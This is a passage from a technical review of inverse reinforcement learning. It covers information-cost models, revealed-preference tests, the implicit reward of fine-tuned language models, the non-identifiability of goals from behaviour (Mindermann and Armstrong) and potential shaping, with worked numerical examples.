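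Ortega and Braun also apply their formula to chance events. The default is then the agent's model of the world, and a separate parameter $\kappa$ replaces $\beta$. A positive $\kappa$ makes the agent expect good outcomes more than its model warrants, and a negative $\kappa$ does the same for bad outcomes. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of falling on the icy path and would lose 20 if it fell. At $\kappa = -0.1$, it acts as if the chance of falling were 28%.

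### Paying for attention

So far the agent has brought its default with it from somewhere else. In the economic theory of rational inattention, the default instead fits the agent's present circumstances. The agent doesn't know the state until it pays attention, and attention costs $1/\beta$ times the mutual information between state and action:

$$I = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a)}, \qquad \bar\pi(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

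Here $p(s)$ is the probability of each state and $\bar\pi$ is the agent's average behaviour across states. An agent that does the same thing in every state has zero information penalty, since it doesn't need to know the state. For any given policy, $\bar\pi$ is the default that minimises this penalty. The solution is therefore the same as before, with $\bar\pi$ in place of $\pi_0$.

If the theory is right, the analyst can separate habit from desire by calculating $\bar\pi$ from the record of choices. Suppose two states are equally likely and $\beta = 1$, and the agent picks A over B 80% of the time in the first state and 40% of the time in the second. Then $\bar\pi$ picks A 60% of the time, which implies that A is worth 0.98 more than B in the first state and B is worth 0.81 more than A in the second. An analyst who assumed a uniform default would put A ahead by 1.39 in the first state and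 B ahead by only 0.41 in the second, overrating A by 0.41 in both. If the agent instead picks A 80% of the time in both states, the theory implies that it is indifferent between A and B. These inferences assume that the agent has adapted to these two states. Someone who has just moved to a new city may still have habits that suited the old one.

Economists also test whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents such tests as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and uses them to detect radars that adapt to their targets. The classic result is Afriat's theorem. Suppose coffee costs 2 and cake costs 1 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. A customer buys two coffees on Monday and two cakes on Tuesday, spending 4 each day. The alternative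 would have cost only 2 each time, so the customer must prefer two coffees to two cakes on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, which no utility function that increases with both goods can explain.

Afriat's theorem guarantees that if the data contain no such cycle, some utility function fits them, and an analyst can find one by solving a set of linear inequalities. Krishnamurthy argues that because any increasing transformation of this function fits equally well, a single best estimate is of no use here, and the analyst should work with the whole set of utility functions that fit.

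Krishnamurthy then asks the same question about an agent that also chooses what to observe. Whatever its information cost, such an agent must use what it learns well enough that, across all the occasions when it chose A, no other action would have been better on average. It must also divide its attention so that swapping attention levels between problems would not raise its total expected utility. Suppose an agent guesses which of two equally likely states has occurred, and is right 70% of the time when the prize is 10 and 90% of the time when the prize is 2. Its average winnings from the two problems add up to $7 + 1.8 = 8.8$. Swapping the two levels of attention would have kept the total information cost the same and raised the winnings to $9 + 1.4 = 10.4$. If the agent's utility is the prize, no information cost of any form can explain this behavior.

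An agent that is right 70% of the time for the small prize and 85% for the large one passes this test, but it doesn't fit the mutual-information cost with a fixed $\beta$, which predicts 98.6% for the large prize. The general test therefore accepts much more behavior than the formula does. The test also requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, because any data would pass if every outcome were assigned a utility of zero.

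### Inferring the bias when the goal is given

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses information costs to describe how people fall short of a goal that the analyst specifies. It divides the factors that produce behaviour into those the analyst fixes and those the analyst infers. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner and infers the reward. The paper's main example instead fixes the reward as what a doctor ought to care about and infers how the doctor's decisions depart from it.

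Their agent faces three information penalties. The first is for moving its decisions away from a default policy, such as clinical guidelines, and the weight on this penalty sets the agent's flexibility, written $\beta$ here. The second is for using a model of the world that differs from a neutral reading of the evidence, and its weight sets the agent's optimism, which works like $\kappa$ above. The third is for changing its beliefs about the patient in surprising ways, and its weight sets the agent's adaptivity.

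Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on simulated doctors. Half the patients are ill, and each test is 70% accurate. The reward is 10 for a correct diagnosis, −36 for a wrong one and −1 for each test. A neutral doctor diagnoses the disease after three positive tests, when its probability is 93%. One biased doctor overestimates how informative the tests are, and another interprets them correctly but is slow to adapt and accepts less evidence. Both diagnose the disease after two positive tests, when its probability is 84%.

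From 1,000 simulated records, the method could distinguish the two doctors, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to do. The ordinary method estimated that the first doctor minds a wrong diagnosis 2.70 times as much as they value a correct one, and the second 2.60 times, with margins of about 0.3. The true ratio was 3.60 for both, so its estimates made two different biases look like the same lower concern about errors. The comparison was unequal, however, because the new method was given the correct reward and data from its own model of the agent, while the ordinary method had to estimate the reward under a false assumption about the agent. Neither method inferred the reward and the bias together.

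The real data came from 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, whose doctors decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. Jarrett and colleagues assumed that a scan subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward and that becoming more than 90% sure of the patient's condition adds 2.5. They found that doctors were less optimistic about patients with a genetic risk factor, women, and patients over 75 than about patients overall, which they note fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

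The inferred optimism parameter was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with the genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. A higher value means less optimism. At 3.86, a model of the world that predicts 2.5 more units of reward gets 1.9 times the weight it should. At 602 and 2,265, it gets 1.004 and 1.001 times the weight, respectively. The doctors were effectively neutral about the three subgroups, so the large differences between the subgroups' values hardly matter in practice.

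Jarrett and colleagues also assumed a uniform default for simplicity. If doctors routinely scan older patients more often, the model can only represent that habit as a bias or as a response to the evidence. Jarrett and colleagues describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and don't claim that doctors think this way. That is fair, but it also means the results don't show whether the doctors were wrong.

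### The implicit reward of a language model

Analysts usually have to guess a person's default, but they may have a copy of a fine-tuned language model's default. This is because developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a decision process in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics are known exactly. Only the reward is missing, and developers have to build it from data.

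If we treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action, the training objective is Ortega and Braun's, with the reference model as the default. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward in training. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(x)$$

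(Many papers on fine-tuning write $\beta$ for the size of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.) The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 10% to 40% and lowers that of "no" from 90% to 60%, then at $\beta = 1$ the reward for "yes" was 1.79 higher than for "no", even though "no" is still more likely. But the ratio can't be used to compare rewards across prompts.

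Real training stops short of the optimum, so the log-ratio gives the reward for which the current model would be optimal. This reward may differ from the one the developers used. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that under mild conditions any pair of models defines such a reward, whether or not one was trained from the other. Because the formula fits any such pair, only other tests can show whether the implicit reward is informative.

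Researchers also apply the ratio to parts of a response. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) splits it into a sum over tokens and uses it in place of a separate reward model. In the sequential solution, the log-ratio for a single token equals $\beta[Q(s,a) - V(s)]$, so it includes the model's expected future reward as well as the reward for that token. How well the ratio scores parts of a response also depends on training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns of a mismatch in one such method. The method fits the ratio to whether the whole response is correct, but then uses it to score unfinished responses.

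Most of the evidence comes from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model without a separate reward model. It trains the language model's implicit reward to be higher for the responses people chose than for those they rejected. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, this implicit reward was consistently worse than an explicit reward model.

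Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with the same data and loss function. The explicit kind computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better of two responses first, where guessing would give 50%.

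| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward is least accurate when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. The researchers explain that training raises the probability of particular tokens and can lower that of others with the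 same meaning. An analyst who reads the log-ratio as a goal may therefore conclude that the model prefers certain phrases when the developers rewarded an opinion.

The ratio can also hold information that never appears in the model's output. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, yet the model couldn't produce a single correct route. Training can make correct routes many times more likely and still leave them too rare to appear. The analyst needs the model's probabilities as well as samples of its output to see this.

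Explicit reward models aren't a perfect standard either. Christian and colleagues studied ten of them, built on Llama and Gemma language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. So some of what a reward model appears to have learned from people comes from the language model it was built on.

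They found the same difference in the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities. To test this weighted score, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to use ten words related to authority more often, and the score recovered those words better than any alternative they tried. With the weighted score, "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

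The weighted score is better than the original formula at finding where two models noticeably differ, but it no longer estimates the reward. If one word's probability goes from 0.1% to 1% and another's goes from 40% to 50%, the log-ratio is ten times as large for the first word, but the weighted score is eight times as large for the second.

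## Whether behaviour alone can separate a goal from the planning behind it

Each method so far assumes something about the agent, such as the form of its planner, its beliefs or its reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that inferring goals without such assumptions stays hard even with complete data on behaviour. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano considers the problem wide open.

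More data and computation give better predictions, but a perfect model of someone who mistakenly walks to closed cafés will reproduce that mistake. To do better than the person, a system needs a way to identify their mistakes, which predictive accuracy doesn't provide. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that there is a principled answer. If we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue.

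Mindermann and Armstrong reach a similar conclusion more formally. They assume the analyst knows the environment and the agent's whole policy $\pi$, so further observation adds no information. They treat the agent's beliefs as part of the planner $p$, so $p$ maps a reward function directly to a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$, and the analyst has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

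### Any goal fits any behaviour

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. One such planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Someone walking to a café could therefore want coffee, locked doors or a broken leg, and for each of these goals there is a planner that would produce the same walk.

The problem also appears if we write the inference in terms of probabilities:

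$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The analyst needs $P(p)$, a prior over planners, to calculate how well any reward explains the behaviour. Evans and colleagues supplied this prior themselves by listing a few types of agent and giving each a probability.

An assistant that acts under this ignorance can do very badly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose it has to send the agent to one of two cafés, one worth 1 and the other $-1$. The wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one. If the assistant doesn't know which café is which, it can toss a coin and lose 1 on average, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case average loss.

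Behaviour alone cannot separate a goal from the planning behind it, because for any reward the analyst can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour in every environment. Watching the agent in more environments therefore does not remove the ambiguity, although it can remove some ambiguity about an optimal agent's rewards. The ambiguity is also more serious than not knowing the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

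Mindermann and Armstrong don't claim this result is surprising, since they have assumed nothing about the planner. The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple hypotheses, and a planner that turns a wish for a broken leg into a walk to a café seems complicated.

### Three degenerate explanations

Suppose the café-goer walks to the closed café until it hears about the closure, and to the open café afterwards. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three explanations from a policy alone, which they call degenerate:

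- The indifferent planner ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$. The reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is $-1$ for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else.

All three predict the café-goer's behaviour perfectly, but they have very different implications for someone who wants to help.

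| Explanation | What the café-goer wants | Why it walks to the closed café | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Coffee | It thinks the café is open | Tell it about the closure |
| Indifferent | Nothing | It does so whatever it wants | Nothing makes a difference |
| Greedy | To go to the closed café before the news and to the open one after it | This is what it wants | It needs no help |
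| Anti-greedy | To avoid doing exactly that | It always does what it likes least | Make it do something else |

Telling the agent about the closure can distinguish a false belief from a preference for locked doors, but it can't rule out any of these explanations, because the complete policy already includes the agent's response to the news. In a talk about the result, Armstrong says one of the simplest explanations of human behaviour is that people are fully rational, so every decision anyone has ever made was the best one possible.

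### How simple they are

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its shortest program.

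The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable explanation, making it the simplest. To exclude such tricks, Mindermann and Armstrong require a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as running a planner on a reward function, turning a policy into a planner that ignores its input, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and reversing signs. A language is $c$-reasonable if the combinations of these operations that the proof needs never add more than $c$ bits. This condition is modest because each operation takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language.

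Now take the simplest compatible pair $(p,R)$. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$, and a few more operations turn $\pi$ into the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ with a reward of zero. Therefore

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. No explanation of the behaviour can be more than $c$ bits simpler than these three.

If $-p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$, then $(-p,-R)$ is compatible with the observed behaviour whenever $(p,R)$ is. Under the reversed pair, the café-goer hates coffee and consistently fails to avoid it. A program that searches for the lowest value is as short as one that searches for the highest, so preferring simpler explanations hardly helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

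However, showing that the three degenerate pairs are "about as simple" does not complete the argument. Under a prior that halves with every bit, an explanation that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, a degenerate pair that contained it plus 20 more bits would be very improbable. The argument therefore also depends on the reasonable pair being more complex than the degenerate ones.

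### Is the reasonable explanation more complex?

Mindermann and Armstrong call this premise a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. One of their arguments is that a reasonable account of a person has to include their biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. Such an account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

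Another argument is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles about risk, and some change their minds when they hear the other side. Any account of someone's goals and errors therefore includes information about whoever gave it, and that information is not in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong describe this failure as indicative but not a proof.

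These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complex, but the question is whether it is more complex than the shortest program for the same behaviour, which may also be very complex. Consider a simulated agent that walks to a café in a town of 10,000 squares, with four possible moves on each. Listing its move on every square takes 20,000 bits. If the planner takes 1,000 bits and naming the café's square takes about 13, the shortest program for the policy is probably the reasonable pair of planner and goal, at about 1,013 bits. An indifferent planner is longer, because it must either store the whole list or encode the real goal and planner in another form. The conjecture is probably false for this agent, though Mindermann and Armstrong propose it only for people.

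A good defence of the conjecture compares what an analyst can compute from each pair. A reasonable pair determines a table $B$ of how much reward the agent loses through its errors in every situation. For the degenerate pairs this table is trivial, with zero loss everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same loss at every step for the anti-greedy one. A reasonable pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both $\pi$ and $B$, while a degenerate pair only has to produce $\pi$. The reasonable pair will be longer unless $B$ is easy to get from the shortest program for $\pi$.

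For the agent in the town, $B$ is easy to get because the shortest program already has a goal and a planner as separate parts. For people, whether the two are separate depends on how the brain works. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes, and if he is right, the shortest program may have no part that is clearly the reward. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can predict better even if it ignores the structure experts believe in. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but the language models that were best at predicting the next word at the time treated language essentially as a chain.

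Nobody can settle the question by measurement, because no general method computes Kolmogorov complexity and nobody has a program for a person. The developers of a trained neural network have its program, but it usually consists of a huge number of weights, and having them doesn't show whether a shorter description would contain a separate goal.

### Other measures of simplicity

The greedy explanation looks wasteful because the planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers in order to find the rewarded one. This suggests penalizing computing time. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider two measures that do this. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other adds the running time itself.

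Neither measure excludes the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once. The logarithmic measure barely affects the greedy planner, since with four possible actions, running the policy four times adds just 2 bits. For the stricter measure, Mindermann and Armstrong give the planner access to the source code of its reward function. The planner can then recognise a reward of the form "1 for doing what this policy does" and run the policy directly. They only sketch the proof, and for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs it depends on this access to source code.

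Penalising time heavily can favour a degenerate pair. Suppose the planner in the town takes 8 million steps to compute its policy. The stricter measure then gives the reasonable pair a score of about 8 million, but gives a stored list of moves only about 30,000, from 20,000 bits and some 10,000 steps to read them out. Under that measure, an agent that deliberates would look like one that follows a list. The logarithmic measure favours the reasonable pair, with a score of about 1,036 against 20,013 for the list.

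Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the café-goer might ignore its reward on weekdays and greedily follow it at weekends. The formal results cover only particular measures of complexity. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing a forum post by Armstrong, says that the proof does not clearly extend to every complexity penalty that machine-learning researchers use, though he thinks it suggests that the others would fail too.

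### One planner with many known goals

Physicists could also explain the history of the universe either by laws and starting conditions or by a single "law" that lists every event. They have evidence for the first explanation because they see the same laws act on many different conditions. The analyst lacks such evidence about a person's planner because they see it act on only one reward function.

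Suppose the analyst can move the café around the town and record a policy for each location, knowing that the agent wants to reach it every time. A planner that ignores its reward would produce the same policy for every location, so it no longer fits the recorded policies. The analyst also can't invent a reward for following the policy or reverse the signs, because the rewards are now given. A planner that stores lists of moves needs 20,000 bits per location, or 2 million for a hundred locations. The real planner with a hundred named squares needs about 2,300 bits in total.

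The analyst could still define a planner that works properly for the known goals and acts arbitrarily for any other. But this planner needs an extra rule, so a preference for simplicity now disfavors it.

Like Reddy and colleagues' method for learning beliefs from known tasks, this works only if the agent's beliefs and planning stay the same in tasks where its goal is unknown. The agent must also want what the experimenter assumes it wants. Someone paid for correct answers, for example, may mainly want to go home early. Algorithms that learn biases and rewards together often either use known goals in this way or assume that the agent is close to optimal.

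### Defining a goal by what the agent achieves

Another approach defines having a goal so that the degenerate explanations score badly. One proposal compares the complexity of a policy with that of the goal it serves. In a simplified version that omits the agent's beliefs, a policy is goal-directed to degree $g$ for a utility function $U$ if every policy that obtains at least as much utility has complexity at least $K(U) + g$, where $K(U)$ is the complexity of $U$.

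Suppose that no policy simpler than 1,013 bits reaches the café in the town as quickly as the agent does. Describing the goal takes 13 bits, so $g$ is 1,013 − 13 = 1,000. In the greedy explanation, the reward is about as complex as the policy, so $g$ is near zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, standing still does just as well as walking to the café, so $g$ is again near zero. If the agent supposedly hates the café it keeps walking to, standing still does better, so $g$ is low there too.

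*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead restricts what the goal can be about. In one example, a mouse moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. The analyst picks a decision, here the mouse's movement, and a target, here whether it gets the cheese. The analyst then measures how well the mouse's behaviour is predicted by assuming that it optimises a utility function that depends only on the target. This excludes a reward for moving as the mouse moves, because that reward depends on the movement and the position of the cheese. The reward would be allowed if the analyst included both in the target.

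Both definitions assume that an agent's behaviour is good at achieving its goal. That is reasonable for the mouse but not for the café-goer. Until the café-goer hears the news, its behaviour is very good at getting it to a locked door but never gets it any coffee. The full version of the complexity-based proposal can allow for this by letting the agent have its own beliefs, at an additional penalty, but the analyst then has to judge whether a strange belief or a strange goal better explains the behaviour.

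Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested similar restrictions. One proposed that the planner should do much better than random at getting the reward. Another replied that human actions may be making a terrible future more likely in ways nobody understands yet, and an AI using this rule might infer that people want that future. A third gave the example of someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which is enough to reject a reward that favours stabbing.

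Armstrong answered that ruling out any particular reward takes at most one bit of information, but that many wrong rewards would remain. He thought the analyst would have to add so much information to reach the right one that they would in effect be specifying it by hand. The commenter objected that each test excludes a large class of rewards, not just one. Neither estimated how many tests it would take, so the exchange leaves open how much information an analyst has to add.

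### Looking inside the agent

If behaviour isn't enough, perhaps the analyst can examine how the agent produces it. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect, based on his confidence, that he will.

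Inspecting her program could distinguish these explanations. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this only works if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. If it represents her chance of losing, the conclusion reverses. In a person, the analyst would have to work out what the brain's internal signals mean. Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a comment to Armstrong, guessing that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a way to translate it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

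Armstrong's post describes an agent whose goal is unclear even though its whole program is known. The agent keeps pressing one button until an observer presses a switch, then changes to a second button. Pressing the switch again changes it back. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop, as coercive brain surgery would. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from a social obligation to press the first. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

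This agent is so simple that it may not have a goal at all, so the example doesn't show that inspection would fail for a more complex one. If an agent's program predicts the outcomes of several actions and compares them, that is good evidence that its planner doesn't ignore its reward. The analyst must still make assumptions about which internal quantity is the reward and whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

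### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. These assumptions specify which rewards are more likely or what counts as roughly rational. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. An analyst may make one before the inference starts. Steinhardt and Evans describe a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. An analyst whose program labels this as an action has already made an assumption about whether reflexes reveal what a person values.

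The assumptions don't have to be elaborate. For the café-goer, two are enough:

- Its reward depends only on where it ends up and what it gets there, and not on what it knew when it set out.
- It chooses better by its own standards once it knows that the café is closed.

The greedy and anti-greedy explanations violate the first assumption, because their rewards for walking to the closed café change when the agent hears the news. The second assumption rules out a reward of zero, a preference for locked doors and a hatred of coffee, because under each of these the choice after the news is no better than the choice before it. This leaves an agent that prefers the open café to a locked door.

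The second assumption also requires the analyst to distinguish information from manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the products and infers that they like the products. The purchases are consistent with rational buyers who want the products, but also with advertisements that overrode people's planning without changing what they wanted.

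## Which assumptions identify the reward, and the cost of a wrong one

An analyst can infer rewards from behaviour by assuming a planner, which is a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Even if the planner is right, more than one reward usually fits the behaviour. For example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*). A small error in the planner can also cause a large error in the inferred reward.

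### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. We pick any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, for each state, and set

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole route, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

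Suppose an agent at home can go straight to a café or walk through a park first. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it gets a reward of 10 for the step into the café. If we give the park a potential of 200 and everywhere else a potential of zero, the rewards change as follows.

| Action | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home straight to café | 10 | 10 |
| Home to park | 0 | 180 |
| Park to café | 10 | −190 |

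Going straight to the café is worth 10 under both the plain reward and the shaped one. Going through the park is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the plain reward and $180 - 0.9 \times 190 = 9$ under the shaped one. An agent that only wants coffee therefore behaves exactly like one that gets a large reward for setting out for the park and a large penalty for leaving it.

For an agent that gets a bonus for varied choices, Shehab and colleagues use a formula for every reward that fits a given policy. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward that doesn't change over time, it is

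$$R(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s')$$

For any choice of state values $\nu(s)$, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal with those values. If we choose zero everywhere, the reward is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions the agent takes more often. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. This reward resembles the greedy explanation of the café-goer, but if the assumed planner is correct, it is also a shaped version of the true reward, with the agent's own value function as the potential.

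### What each observation model leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, multiplication by a positive number and redistribution can turn one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same, so it matters only if the reward can depend on where an action leads. For example, if an agent falls on 40% of icy walks, adding 3 to the reward for falling and subtracting 2 from the reward for arriving safely doesn't affect any choice.

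Under the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$, shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities in the reward. The same is true of the maximum-causal-entropy model, in which the agent gets a bonus for varied choices and accounts for its own later randomness. An analyst who uses the correct one of these models, with the correct dynamics and discount factor, will therefore rank all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

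An optimal agent's choices reveal less about its reward than a Boltzmann agent's. The optimal agent goes straight to the café whether it values the park at 0.5 or at −100, because the direct route is better for any value below 1. The analyst learns which policy is best but not how the others compare. A Boltzmann agent would take the park route on 38% of walks if it valued the park at 0.5, and almost never if it valued it at −100.

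Shaping does no harm while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. If someone pays the agent 2 to set out for the park, that route is worth 11 under both the plain and the shaped reward, so the predicted response is the same. But the two rewards can lead to different predictions if the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs, because the reward it had learned from was tied to the original dynamics. A method that learns the potential as a separate term produced a reward that let the ant learn a new way to crawl. The proof that this method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state.

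### Supplying the missing numbers

In a town with 100 squares and four possible moves on each, a policy contains 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to one. A reward function contains 400, one for each move on each square. The analyst is missing one number for each square, and these 100 numbers are the potential.

Economists often supply these numbers by assuming they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In the café example, knowing that the step from the park to the café is worth 10 would rule out the shaped reward. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who studied serialised fiction and assumed that readers who stop reading get zero from then on. This let them work out how much readers value each episode now and how much they expect from later ones. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour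 perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new conditions may be too.

Another option is to choose the simplest reward that fits. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own potentials. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the reward with the fewest changes, and a second method that looks for a reward built from few features. They report accurate results in simulated grid worlds, but the methods are only as good as the assumption that the agent's reward has one of these forms.

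Analysts usually assume a value for the discount factor as well. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that choices can identify it if the agent's beliefs are correct and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. For example, if we know that coffee is worth 10 by either route and that the park is worth nothing, a gap of 1 between the values of the two routes implies $10 - 10\gamma = 1$, so $\gamma = 0.9$.

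In the town, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics would add another 39,600 unknowns. This is why economists either assume that beliefs are correct or fix the reward, as in the study of tennis serves. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume that the agent's beliefs match those transitions.

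### Several environments, horizons or agents

Changing the dynamics can reveal the potential. Rawat and Rust cite a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that identifies the reward up to a constant if the analyst observes the agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Suppose the path to the park is blocked on 1% of attempts, which sends the agent back home to choose again. The park route is still worth 9.0 under the plain reward, but it is now worth 10.8 under the shaped reward, because the agent collects 180 each time it sets out and avoids the −190 when the path is blocked. A Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$ will go straight to the café 73% of the time under the plain reward but only 31% of the time under the shaped one.

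The potential is easy to detect here because it is large. With a potential of 2 instead of 200, the two percentages would be 73.1 and 72.8, and the analyst would need about 60,000 walks to tell them apart with much confidence. Rawat and Rust also cite Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who show that with limited data the possible error in the reward depends on how much the dynamics of the environments differ.

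The analyst may not need to identify the reward completely. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues prove that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the inferred reward will still work in new environments. Yao and colleagues show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. Intuitively, this works because a potential that cancels at one discount factor doesn't cancel at another.

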